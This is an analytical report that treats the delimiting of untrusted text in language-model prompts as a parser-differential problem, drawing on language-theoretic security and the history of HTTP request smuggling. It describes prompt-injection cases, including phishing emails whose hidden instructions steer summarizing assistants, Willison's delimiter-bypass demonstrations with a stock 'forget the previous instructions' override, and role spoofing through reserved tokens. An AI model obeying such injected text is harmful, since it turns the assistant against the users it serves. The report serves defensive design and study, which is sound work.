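# Delimiting untrusted content for language models as a parser-differential problem

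## How untrusted text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Developers build applications on these models by writing instructions, such as "Summarize the following email", and adding the material the task needs. The combined text is the *prompt*. Part of it often comes from someone who is neither the developer nor the user, such as the sender of an email, the owner of a web page or a job applicant. This text is *untrusted content*, because an attacker may control it. In a *prompt injection* attack, untrusted content gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions. A common first defence is to surround the untrusted content with *delimiters*, which are quotation marks, tags or other marks that show where a piece of the prompt begins or ends.

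An assistant that summarizes incoming email processes messages from unknown senders, and attackers already write some messages to manipulate it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign analyzed by the security company Barracuda, in which one email carried both a password-protected attachment to lure the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the attachment, the hidden instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was.

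### From email to token numbers

The email passes through several ordinary programs before it reaches the model. The first is the *prompt assembler*, which joins instructions and untrusted content into one sequence and can be as short as a line of code. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) shows the simplest layout, in which a line labelled "Prompt" contains the developer's instruction to assess a job candidate and a line labelled "Data" contains the candidate's CV. In the email assistant's version, a stranger wrote the email after the "Data" label, and the developer wrote everything before it.

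Most chat models take a list of messages, each with a role. The *system* role holds the developer's standing instructions, *user* holds what the person using the application sends, *assistant* holds the model's own earlier replies, and *tool* holds the results of programs the model has called, such as a mailbox search. Some roles also take priority over others. OpenAI's API reference describes developer messages, which replace system messages in its newer models, as instructions to follow regardless of what the user sends.

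The developer decides which role the email goes under. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for prompts, has a separate tool role but also lists external input and tool results as content for the user role. Prompts in published code usually have a simpler structure than the interface allows. According to *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts in software, 64% of prompts have two messages, and 96% of those consist of a system message followed by a user message. Another 27% have only one message. If a single-message prompt contains an email, the email and the instruction have the same role, so the model cannot use the role to distinguish them.

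The *chat template* then turns the list into one sequence. Each model has its own template, which adds marks to show where messages start or end and who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library for running models, compares two models built on Mistral-7B. One model's template puts a pair of bracketed marks around each user message, while the other's puts a label before each speaker's text. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong marks.

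According to the same documentation, the template for many models must add a final mark that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the template's output as a single flat sequence of tokens. The model receives that sequence rather than separate messages, and a conversation is a way of formatting it.

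A *tokenizer* is a program that converts text into *tokens*, the units of a model's input. Each token is a numbered entry in a fixed vocabulary and may stand for a whole word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Some entries are *reserved tokens*, which mark structure such as the start of a turn or of a tool result. In Qwen3, an open-weight model family, the mark that opens a message is twelve characters long. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that these characters can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary tokens, and that both versions decode to the same text, so they look identical in the application's logs. When the characters appear in an email, the operator's tokenizer settings determine which version the model receives.

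A language model predicts which token is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on formatted conversations, so that the likely continuation of a question is an answer. In the standard design, the model's only input is a sequence of numbers representing the tokens. No separate field records that the developer wrote tokens 1 to 40 and a stranger wrote tokens 41 to 600.

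### Direct and indirect prompt injection

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides prompt injection attacks by who carries them out. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's main user, whose text is added to the application designer's higher-trust instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker does not interact with the application but changes something the model will read while it runs, such as a document or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against real products, including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing. Until then, people had usually assumed that the person prompting the model was the person using it.

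The email case is indirect and involves three parties. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes them as a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an external source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to direct the agent, but its text does so anyway. The user is often the victim. This is also why the developer Simon Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a person tricks a model into breaking its own rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them. Delimiters around untrusted content matter for indirect injection, because when the attacker is the user, there may be no third-party text to delimit.

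*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* is a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It defines prompt injection as occurring when developers join their instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, still called it unsolved. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) attributes this to models processing system prompts, user queries and retrieved content as a single token sequence, with no reliable way to enforce different privileges for each. Fogel added that the stakes had risen. An injected instruction can make an assistant that only summarizes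 produce a bad summary, but an assistant that can also send mail or make payments can act on the instruction.

### Why joining strings loses the boundary

Part of the problem has nothing to do with language models, and a toy assembler is enough to show it. Let the rule be: write the instruction, then a line break and "Input: ", then the data. Give it the instruction "Summarize." and a piece of data that runs over two lines, "cats" and then "Input: dogs". The result is this:

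```
Summarize.
Input: cats
Input: dogs
```

If the same assembler receives a two-line instruction, "Summarize." followed by "Input: cats", and the data "dogs", it produces an identical string. But "cats" now comes from the developer instead of the stranger.

The assembler is a function *J* that joins an instruction *i*, a fixed separator *s* and data *d* end to end, written *J*(*i*, *d*) = *i* + *s* + *d*. Two different pairs of instruction and data can give the same string, so *J* is not one-to-one and has no inverse. In that case, no person or program can tell from the string alone which pair went in.

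A convention that the data start after the first "Input: " resolves this particular case, as long as the developer's instruction never contains that separator and every later component follows the same convention. But it doesn't specify where the data end, and in a real prompt something nearly always follows the email, even if only the mark that opens the assistant's turn. Suppose the developer adds "Keep it short." after the email. If the email ends with "Reply in French.", the prompt is identical to one where the email lacks that sentence and the developer adds "Reply in French. Keep it short." after it.

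In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form ends up inside a database command and changes what the command does. NIST describes a similar flaw behind many attacks on language model applications, since data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be fully fixed. With parameterised queries, the database engine can never interpret the visitor's input as an instruction, whatever the input contains. David C believes that a language model doesn't distinguish data from instructions internally, so prompt injection may never be fixed as completely.

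Both positions seem right, about different parts of the pipeline. The assembler makes the same mistake in both settings, and careful programming can correct it in both. After assembly, a database engine always applies a grammar that defines what counts as a command, while a model relies on tendencies learned in training.

### What delimiters restore, and Willison's objection

The assembler keeps the email in a separate variable until it joins the text, so the email's start and end are clear up to that point. Developers use delimiters to mark those boundaries in the joined text, and rely on the model to treat whatever lies between them as material to work on.

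Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng taught delimiting in a video course for developers, presented in partnership with OpenAI. Their example asked the model to summarize text between triple backticks. The text included an order to forget the previous instructions and write a poem about panda bears. They explained that, because of the delimiters, the model "kind of knows" that it should summarize this order and not carry it out. Willison (2023) tried the example in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, and it appeared to work. The model reported that the instructor had changed the instructions to ask for a poem.

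Willison then got the model to write the panda poem twice despite the delimiters. In one attempt, he typed the delimiter itself into the input, so that the text to summarize appeared to end early. He considered this a weak objection to delimiters, because an application can strip the delimiter from incoming text or generate a random one for each request that an attacker can't easily guess. The other attempt contained no delimiter. It made it look as if the summary was finished and a new task had begun, and the model followed the injected instructions even though the real delimiters still enclosed the whole input.

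Each of these was a single demonstration on a 2023 model, which shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) measured the rate more recently on five open-weight models. An injected instruction with no delimiter succeeded in 62.5% of cases on average when the system message stated only the task. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the user message as data cut the rate to 4.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and to zero on Ministral-3-8B, but did not lower it on GPT-OSS-20B. The objection therefore holds, but the value of an intact boundary varies greatly from model to model.

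Willison's explanation was that everything in the prompt, delimiters included, gets flattened into a list of integers. This is true, but a list of integers can still carry a boundary if one number is reserved for it and nothing in the email can produce that number. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe how a model could then identify the author of any passage by looking back to the most recent reserved token and reading the role that follows it. A very small network could do this, but the models they tested also relied on writing style and on ordinary text that resembled the reserved tokens.

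The problems shown by Willison's two poems therefore need different fixes. Stripping or randomizing the delimiter prevents the sender of an email from moving the boundary, but doesn't help if the model ignores it. Training the model to respect the boundary would not be enough either if the sender could still choose where it falls.

In the email assistant, the assembler places marks around the email, the template sets the boundaries of each message, and the tokenizer determines which characters become reserved tokens. The model then produces a summary as though the email ended at a certain point, which may not be where the assembler put the closing mark. Ordinarily, no step in the pipeline compares these interpretations. Security researchers call a case where two components interpret the same input differently a *parser differential*. Any design for delimiting untrusted text can therefore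 be examined by asking which component decides where that text begins and ends, and whether all the components agree.

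## Parser differentials and what makes a boundary sound

A *parser* is a program, or part of one, that works out the structure of its input. Browsers, databases and mail servers all contain several, and these disagreed about where pieces of input end long before anyone used a language model to read email. In 2009 Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began working on a theory of why parsers cause so many security holes. Their theory became *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec. The project's home page, *Language-theoretic Security*, attributes the insecurity of the internet to ad hoc input-handling code. It proposes treating all valid input as a formal language and writing the input-handling code as a recognizer for that language.

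A *formal language* is a set of strings, such as all dates in the form 2026-12-05. A *grammar* is a finite list of rules that generates exactly the strings in the set. A *recognizer* is a program that accepts those strings and rejects everything else.

### What LangSec asks of a program

The best-known LangSec slogan is "full recognition before processing", which means that a program should check its whole input against the grammar before acting on any of it, and do nothing if the check fails. Suppose a bank's server instead reads a transfer order field by field and acts as it goes. It debits the sender, then finds letters where the recipient's account number should have digits. The order was invalid from the start, but the money has already left the account. LangSec researchers call this kind of code a *shotgun parser* because it scatters its checks among the instructions that act on the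 input.

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, added two design principles. The first is that a format should be no more complex than its job requires, and its parser no more powerful than the format requires, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the parser can use whatever the parser can compute. The second is that components that exchange messages need equivalent parsers, or the receiver may act on something the sender never meant.

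This advice contradicts Postel's principle, an old rule of internet engineering that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) proposed that programs should be definite about what they accept. They also argued that clarity is a property of the whole format, because whether a message is ambiguous depends on which other messages it could be confused with. For example, a closing tag after an email is ambiguous if the email itself can contain that tag.

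### Seven kinds of error

*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) lists specific input-handling mistakes that a code reviewer could report. Momot and colleagues meant the list to replace the common advice to be more careful with input, which they considered useless.

| Error | What goes wrong | An example they give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shotgun parsing | Checks are scattered through the code that acts on the input | SQL injection, where the database is the only program that checks a visitor's text |
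| Non-minimalist input handling | The parser can compute more than the format needs | A search engine that ran users' scripts in a general-purpose programming language |
| Input language more complex than deterministic context-free | The format is too complex to reason about reliably | Image files whose contents could move the position where a PDF reader wrote its output |
| Differing interpretations | Two components read the same input differently | Android's signature checker and its installer |
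| Incomplete specification | The standard leaves some cases open | An obsolete key exchange, whose standard said little about when part of a key could travel unencrypted |
| Overloaded field | One field carries two kinds of information | A clock-synchronization message whose key number could also mean "no authentication required" |
| Permissive processing | The program accepts malformed input and carries on | The Heartbleed bug, in which requests claimed to hold more data than they did |

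Momot and colleagues reviewed all 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that received an official identifier between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The 12 that would not have been prevented mostly involved cryptography or concurrency.

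That figure is striking for a cryptography library, but it comes from advocates of the method, who sorted the bugs by their own judgement, and it covers one library over eighteen months. It is also an estimate of how many old bugs a different design would have avoided, and it doesn't count any new ones the redesign might have introduced. It's decent evidence that input handling causes many bugs, but weaker evidence of how many LangSec would prevent.

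Several of the errors are easy to find in the email assistant. If the developer puts the email and the instruction under the same role, that role is an overloaded field. If the developer doesn't define where the email ends, the specification is incomplete.

### The formal definition of a differential

In the 2011 report, Sassaman and colleagues described parser differentials with a model of communication. The sender encodes a message *M* with a function *E*, and the receiver decodes the result with a function *D*. The receiver should recover *M*, so a differential is any case where *D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*. A differential is useful to an attacker when *M* is valid for the sender and *D*(*E*(*M*)) is valid for the receiver, because neither side then detects an error.

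For a prompt, *M* is the pair of instruction and data, (*i*, *d*), and *E* is the assembler's joining function *J*. The toy assembler gave two different pairs the same string, so any *D* must be wrong about at least one of them. If *J* isn't one-to-one, a differential exists for every possible reader, and training can't produce a model that interprets every pair correctly.

In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023), Ali and Smith started from a related definition that compares two receivers. Under this definition, a parser differential occurs when two parsers accept the same valid input but build different *parse trees*, which are diagrams of how the parts of an input fit together. They then examined eighteen real examples and found that many didn't meet this definition.

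Often the input is invalid, and both parsers accept it when they should reject it. In other cases the specification leaves room for disagreement. JSON, a common data format, pairs names with values, and its standard recommends but doesn't require that the names in an object be unique. If a payment order gives the recipient twice, one parser may keep the first value and another the last. Two programs can even parse the input into identical trees and then use them differently, as when one ignores a header that the next one obeys.

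Ali and Smith also have a category for ambiguous delimiters. One parser reads the whole input *w*, while the other splits *w* into *w*₁ and *w*₂ and stops after *w*₁ because it interprets some character as the end. Willison's first panda poem worked this way.

In their oddest category, one of the parsers is a human. In a campaign that HP reported in 2022, attackers embedded a document in a PDF file and gave it a name that read like part of a sentence. When the PDF reader asked the user for permission to open the document, the name blended into the warning, so the file appeared to have passed a check. The user had no reliable way to tell which words were the file name, although the software could distinguish them.

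### Why LangSec prefers simple formats

Whether a tool can check two parsers for differentials depends on the complexity of the input language. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them.

| Class of language | Small example | Memory the recognizer needs | Can an algorithm always tell whether two recognizers accept the same language? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
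| Regular | An opening mark, any number of letters, a closing mark | A fixed amount | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Balanced brackets, such as (()()) | A stack, with only one possible move at each step | Yes, though the general method is impractical |
| Context-free in general | Even-length strings that read the same backwards, such as "abba" | A stack, plus guesses | No |
| Context-sensitive | A number in decimal, then exactly that many letters | Working space proportional to the input | No |
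| Recursively enumerable | All computer programs that eventually halt | Unlimited | No |

A machine that reads the "abba" example from left to right can't detect the middle, so it has to guess when to stop storing letters and start comparing them. Brackets require no guessing, because an opening bracket always goes onto the stack and a closing one always takes one off. The "abba" language has an unambiguous grammar but isn't deterministic, so Sassaman and colleagues were mistaken when they wrote that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic. An unambiguous format can therefore fall outside the class that LangSec recommends.

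A "no" in the last column means that the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair. Poças, Silva and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence*, credit the result for context-free grammars to Bar-Hillel and colleagues in 1961. In rough outline, the standard argument starts with any computer program and builds a context-free grammar for all strings that are *not* a complete record of that program running and then halting. This grammar generates every string exactly when the program never halts, because then no such record exists. A tool that could compare it with a grammar for all strings would therefore determine whether the program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

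Whether an algorithm could decide equivalence for deterministic context-free languages stayed an open question for decades, until Géraud Sénizergues proved that one exists, which won him the Gödel Prize. According to *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018), the best upper bound on its running time is a tower of exponentials that grows with the size of the problem. Momot and colleagues concede that software developers can hardly check their parsers this way. Equivalence is much easier to decide for some narrower classes. Poças and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method for simple grammars, in which the next symbol always determines which rule applies, and one also exists for deterministic recognizers of regular languages.

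Ali and Smith noticed that these results address only whether two parsers accept the same set of prompts. Parsers that do can still disagree about where the email ends, so a developer needs them to build the same trees. Whether they do is decidable for all context-free grammars, deterministic or not. The method is to rewrite every rule so that it puts brackets around whatever it produces. If one grammar groups *abc* as *ab* and then *c*, and the other as *a* and then *bc*, the rewritten grammars generate ((*ab*)*c*) and (*a*(*bc*)), which are different strings. The brackets also make both grammars deterministic, so the algorithm for deterministic grammars applies.

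So undecidability is a weaker argument for simple formats than the LangSec papers suggest. The practical argument still holds, though, because parsers in real software are seldom written as grammars. Ali and Smith found one that looked for a keyword by running the text-search tool grep. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide what arbitrary programs accept, which is why Momot and colleagues want developers to generate parsers from a formal grammar. It's safer still for two components to share a parser. The 2011 report describes Dejector, a tool from 2005 that uses PostgreSQL's own grammar to check database queries before they run. Rival tools used a different grammar for SQL, so a query could pass their checks as harmless and do something else in the database. Dejector avoided this problem but depended on one particular revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

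A very simple program can check the boundary around an email, whatever the email is about, because checking the boundary doesn't require recognizing everything inside it. The frame can be a regular language: an opening mark, any symbols other than the closing mark, and then the closing mark. Taken literally, LangSec would require the email itself to be recognized too, which would rule out email assistants. No grammar captures ordinary English, and Momot and colleagues consider any input too complex for a standard grammar notation too complex to be safe.

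### When the receiving parser is right

Input can do damage even when it is parsed correctly. Erik Poll's *LangSec revisited* (2018) divides input flaws into two kinds. In a *processing flaw*, a program handles its input wrongly, as when an oversized image makes a viewer overwrite its own memory. In a *forwarding flaw*, a front-end program passes malicious input to a back-end service, which parses it correctly and does harm by carrying it out. SQL injection is a classic forwarding flaw. The database is designed to run the queries it receives, and the website accidentally exposes that feature to strangers.

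Momot and colleagues classed SQL injection as shotgun parsing because the website leaves the checking to the database. Poll isn't sure that shotgun parsing can be avoided here, because the database exists to process queries and will always have to do some parsing of its own.

SQL injection still counts as a differential under the formal definition, since the database recovers something other than the website's intended pair of command and data. A forged closing tag in an email fits the same pattern. Another of Poll's examples is closer to the harder case. A Word document can contain a macro, a small program that runs when someone opens the file. Word reads the file correctly, including where the macro starts and stops, and then runs the macro as designed. Willison's second panda poem looks similar, since the delimiters stayed intact and the model used the same ability to follow written instructions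 that makes it useful.

Poll lists *input sanitization* among several habits that lead to forwarding flaws or to bad repairs. A *sanitizer* is code that deletes or rewrites parts of untrusted content before passing it on. It often does this by *escaping*, which means rewriting characters so that the next parser reads them as data and not as structure. The right escaping depends on where the text is going. An email's subject line might end up in a database query, a web page, a file name or a prompt, each with its own special characters, and the program often can't know which when the email arrives. PHP once had a setting called "magic quotes" that put backslashes before certain characters in all incoming data. The PHP community took years to agree that this was a bad idea, and removed the setting in 2012.

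Joining strings is another bad habit, which Poll describes as a form of *unparsing*. A program such as a prompt assembler flattens separate pieces into text and relies on the next parser to recover the same pieces.

*Strings Considered Harmful* (Poll, 2018) extends the complaint to strings in general. A string variable can hold a user name, a web address or a fragment of code, and its type doesn't show which, or whether any earlier step has checked it. A string is unparsed by definition, so each component that receives one may have to parse it again, perhaps differently. A function that accepts any string often accepts a whole language, including features the caller never needed.

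His remedies mostly avoid strings. For databases the main one is the *parameterised query*, in which the program sends a command with an empty slot:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database parses this command while the slot is still empty, which fixes the command's structure. The program then supplies the customer's name separately. Even if the name contains quotation marks or SQL keywords, the database only compares it with the names in the customer column. The name doesn't need escaping because it never passes through the SQL parser.

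The other remedy is to use the programming language's type system. A program can have one type for web addresses and another for HTML, so that the compiler rejects code that mixes them up. Types can also record trust. Google's engineers use a type called SafeHtml for text that won't run untrusted scripts in a browser, and only a limited set of operations can create a value of that type. A prompt assembler could likewise give emails their own type and reject them where an instruction is required.

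But as Poll points out for systems in general, data keep their types only while they stay within one program or programs that share those types. When the data leave, the program may have to turn them back into a flat sequence, and the risk of parsing errors returns. A prompt always leaves the program as a flat sequence, so the parameterised query has no direct counterpart in a standard language model.

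### Three conditions and a further question

A boundary is *sound* if it is unambiguous and unforgeable, and if every component that relies on it reads it the same way. The LangSec papers don't contain a checklist for delimiters, so these three conditions and the question that follows them are this report's own summary, based on the ideas above.

*Unambiguous* means that every valid prompt has only one reading, so *J* must be one-to-one over all the instructions and data that the format allows. The toy assembler fails this test even without an attacker, since an ordinary email may well contain "Input:" at the start of a line.

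*Unforgeable* means that someone who controls only the untrusted content can't move the boundary, even by breaking the rules of the format. For example, a format might put emails between two fixed tags and declare that emails never contain the closing tag. This format is unambiguous as specified, but if no program enforces the rule, an attacker can move the boundary by sending an email that contains the tag. Unenforced rules like this are one reason Ali and Smith found so many differentials in invalid input.

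Sometimes a boundary can be unforgeable only in a probabilistic sense. If the assembler picks a new random mark of *k* bits for every prompt, and the attacker has to write the email without seeing it, each guess in the email has a 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of matching the mark. At 128 bits that chance is negligible. Knowing who sent the email does not remove the need for a boundary, because a genuine sender can forward a hostile message. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus made the same point about network data. They thought programs should trust such data only after recognizing it, whatever its source.

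*Read alike* means that all the components find the boundary in the same place. Suppose an assembler writes the length of the email before the email, as in "4:café". This format is unambiguous, and nothing in the email can end it early, because no character has a special meaning. But in UTF-8, a common text encoding, "é" takes two bytes. If the assembler counts characters and the reader counts bytes, the reader will stop halfway through the last letter. Sassaman and colleagues advised against length fields in their 2012 article because a reader that gets the length wrong will probably misread everything after it as well.

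The components that have to agree include the tokenizer, the model and any filter that inspects the email. If a filter parses the email differently from the model, the filter may approve one thing while the model acts on another.

A fourth question is whether content that the system has correctly recognized as data can still steer it. Poll's forwarding flaws are the reason to ask this separately. A Word file with a macro could meet all three conditions and still do harm. Data in a parameterised query mostly can't steer the system, because the customer's name can change which rows come back but not what the command does.

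A language model's output is supposed to depend on the email, since a summary that came out the same for every email would be useless. "Steer" therefore has to mean something narrower than "influence", such as causing an action or an answer that follows the email's instructions at the expense of the user's task. That line isn't always sharp. If an email says that its second paragraph is the important one, a good summary might take this into account.

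### Is a language model a parser?

This analysis assumes that a model can be said to parse a prompt, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A conventional parser implements a grammar that someone has written down, or could. The grammar determines which inputs are invalid, and the parser outputs a tree that anyone can inspect. A model has no such grammar, accepts any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, and doesn't output a tree. It may give a boundary more or less weight rather than treat it as either present or absent. If there is no definite function *D*, it's hard to say what *D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M* would mean.

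*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) similarly objects that code injection happens in systems with well-defined parsing boundaries, whereas language models blur the distinction between code and data by design and get much of their flexibility from doing so. The paper concludes that developers should accept the ambiguity and build several layers of defence instead of looking for perfect input sanitization. David C's warning about the comparison with SQL injection rests on a similar view of how models work.

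LangSec has never restricted its claims to parsers with grammars. According to its page of slogans, all software that takes input contains a *de facto* recognizer, often ad hoc and mixed up with the rest of the program. Much of the field is about parsers that nobody designed as parsers. Ali and Smith go further and treat a person reading a warning dialog as a parser, though people have no written grammar for dialog boxes. In this functional sense, a model parses a prompt containing an email if its behaviour depends on where it takes the email to end. An experimenter can test this by moving or removing the marks around the email and observing what changes.

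Von Hippel and Miyazono take a narrower position that avoids the dispute. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), they argue that the security of structured outputs and tool use is inherently a LangSec problem. When a model writes a request to send an email, for instance, an ordinary program has to parse that request before the email is sent. LangSec applies directly to that parsing, but this doesn't settle how to describe the model's own reading of its input.

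The functional sense seems good enough for asking where a model places a boundary, as long as nobody expects the guarantees that come with a grammar. The choice of word matters less for whether a format is unambiguous and whether an email can produce the closing mark, because these conditions depend on the assembler and the tokenizer, which people can analyse like any other programs. Whether the model reads the boundary as those programs do is an empirical question. Experiments can find differentials and estimate how common they are, but without a grammar to compare against, they can't show that none remain.

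## What the smuggling attacks on web and mail servers showed

Web and mail servers face much the same task as a prompt assembler and a model. One program joins messages from different people into a single stream, and the next has to find where each message ends. These servers are conventional parsers with written specifications, and their developers have had decades to make the programs agree. Attackers have still repeatedly made them disagree about where a message ends.

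### Two ways to state the length of a web request

A browser requests a page using HTTP, the main protocol of the web. On a large site, the request first reaches a front server, which may block unwanted traffic or keep copies of popular pages. The front server forwards the remaining requests to a back server that runs the site. To save time, it usually sends many visitors' requests one after another over the same connection. HTTP/1.1, which dates from the 1990s and is still widely used, has no mark separating these requests, so the back server must use the contents of each request to determine where it ends.

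A request that carries data, such as a completed form, can indicate the length of that data in two ways. The Content-Length header gives the number of bytes. The Transfer-Encoding header can instead specify that the data come in chunks, each preceded by its size, with a chunk of size zero marking the end. One request can contain both headers, and they can indicate different lengths.

Suppose the front server follows Content-Length and counts 50 bytes, while the back server follows the chunk sizes and finds the end after 20. The back server will treat the remaining 30 bytes as the start of the next request, which may well come from another visitor. This attack, called *HTTP request smuggling*, lets the attacker write the opening of someone else's request.

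An early HTTP/1.1 specification required servers to ignore Content-Length whenever chunked encoding is also present. James Kettle, director of research at the web security company PortSwigger, pointed out in *HTTP Desync Attacks* (2019) that this rule implicitly allows requests with both headers, so few servers rejected them. Two servers that obey the rule will agree on where a request ends. They can disagree if one of them doesn't support chunked encoding, or doesn't recognize the Transfer-Encoding header because of a stray space, and falls back on Content-Length. Kettle found many such quirks and noted that each is harmless if both servers share it, so an engineer who tests either server alone may find nothing wrong.

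Later, stricter wording in the standard says that a message with both headers "ought to be handled as an error". In *Should servers interpret Transfer-Encoding in 1.0 requests?*, a thread on the standards group's mailing list, participants considered strengthening "ought" because researchers had found that a number of servers still didn't reject such messages.

### Twenty years of patches

Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin described the attack in a 2005 paper for the security company Watchfire. The abstract, which Segal (2005) posted in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*, already explains the attack as a difference in parsing that leaves two devices with different sets of requests. A request could therefore pass through a firewall undetected and reach the web server behind it. The developers of Squid, a widely used proxy server, tightened their parsing in response, and Nordstrom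 (2005), in *whitepaper on HTTP request smuggling*, judged the problem quite manageable. Klein (2020) writes in *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* that not much happened in the field for years afterwards.

Kettle revived the subject in 2019 and earned more than $70,000 in rewards from companies whose sites were vulnerable. One was PayPal, where the flaw gave him control of a script on the login page that could have collected passwords. PayPal responded by having Akamai, the delivery network in front of its site, reject every request with a chunked Transfer-Encoding header. A few weeks later Kettle tried the same header with a line break in the middle. Akamai's servers didn't recognize it and let the request through, but the servers behind them still accepted it, so he was able to compromise the login page again. PayPal then applied a stronger fix.

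Akamai changed its servers about 48 hours after Kettle's presentation, and F5, HAProxy and the developers of the Go programming language also published fixes or workarounds. In a follow-up the next month, Kettle reported new variants that worked on more systems.

The largest case came in 2025. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, was accepting HTTP/2 requests and converting some of them to the older HTTP/1.1 for internal use. Kettle (2025) reported in *HTTP/1.1 must die* that a parsing disagreement inside Cloudflare's network had exposed more than 24 million sites to takeover. Cloudflare reported in *Resolving a request smuggling vulnerability in Pingora* (2025) that it mitigated the flaw within 22 hours and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

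A flaw in Akamai's infrastructure took longer to fix. Bug hunters reported it to the affected companies one by one and collected 74 rewards totalling $221,000. After Kettle contacted Akamai directly, the company took another 65 days to fix it fully. Amazon chose not to fix a difference in how its load balancer and Microsoft's web server parse requests, because a fix would break compatibility with very old client programs that send malformed requests. Customers can turn on stricter settings.

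For *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026), Kettle built an AI system to look for new disagreements. It read 138 internet standards in fragments of one to three sentences and generated 30,000 candidate requests. It tried these on 30,000 websites whose owners permit such testing and found roughly 700 vulnerable targets. That is about 2%, though sites that invite testing aren't a random sample of the web. One of the flaws was in an F5 product line that had needed attention in 2019.

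The most productive candidate exposed more than 200 sites, including an American bank's. It came from a rule in the standard for certain responses. Many servers use the same code to parse requests and responses, and some wrongly applied the rule to requests. Kettle calls this *shared-parser confusion*. The system also found a server that sent two responses to one request without any disagreement about length, which suggests that not every failure of this kind starts with one. Kettle could not turn this into a working attack.

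### Can HTTP/1.1 be repaired?

Kettle argues in a 2025 paper that fixing individual server bugs can't end smuggling attacks, even though every attack in the paper exploits one. HTTP/1.1 separates requests so weakly that a tiny bug can have critical consequences, and the protocol's many special cases keep producing such bugs. Thorough checking at the front server would help, but vendors avoid it for fear of breaking old clients. They rely instead on pattern-matching filters, which attackers bypass. After six years of this, Kettle concluded that more attacks would always follow and that sites should stop using HTTP/1.1 between their front and back servers.

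Kettle's proposed replacement is HTTP/2, which divides messages into binary *frames*. Each frame starts with a fixed-size header that gives the length of the contents, so a server doesn't have to search the text for an end mark or choose between two headers. He says this leaves "zero ambiguity" about length. He expects HTTP/2 servers to have bugs too, but thinks a given bug is much less likely to let an attacker move a boundary.

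In *What about http 1 must die?* (2025), Amos Jeffries, a Squid developer, described Kettle's paper as mostly a list of theoretical flaws that might occur if someone designs a server badly. He answered that servers which follow the standard close several of the holes. His example was headers folded over two lines, where the standard requires a server either to replace the fold with a space before interpreting the headers or to reject the request. He thought Squid had already dealt with all the cases Kettle listed.

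Kettle and his collaborators demonstrated these flaws on live websites, so calling them "theoretical" is unfair, but the point about compliance is a good one. A folded header reopened PayPal's login page to attack, and a front server that followed this rule would have recognized the header or refused the request.

Servers that comply with the standard can still be vulnerable, because it leaves some choices open. For example, a server *may* accept a lone line feed as the end of a line, instead of the usual carriage return and line feed. Kettle found a server that didn't treat two lone line feeds as the end of the headers, which is harmless unless the server sits behind a front server that does.

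Strict servers are also rare for a commercial reason. Willy Tarreau (2011), the main developer of HAProxy, wrote on the standards mailing list well before Kettle's work that if a strict product stops a faulty application from working, the customer blames the product, since competing ones still work. Cloudflare gave a similar reason in 2026, after researchers found more smuggling flaws in Pingora, its open-source proxy framework. Cloudflare said that Pingora deliberately accepts some requests that break the standard because some customers have old HTTP software.

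So Jeffries seems right about what a careful developer can achieve, and Kettle seems right about what happens across thousands of implementations, any two of which may be connected. They also disagree less than it appears, since Jeffries agreed that the time to stop sending HTTP/1 was "fast approaching".

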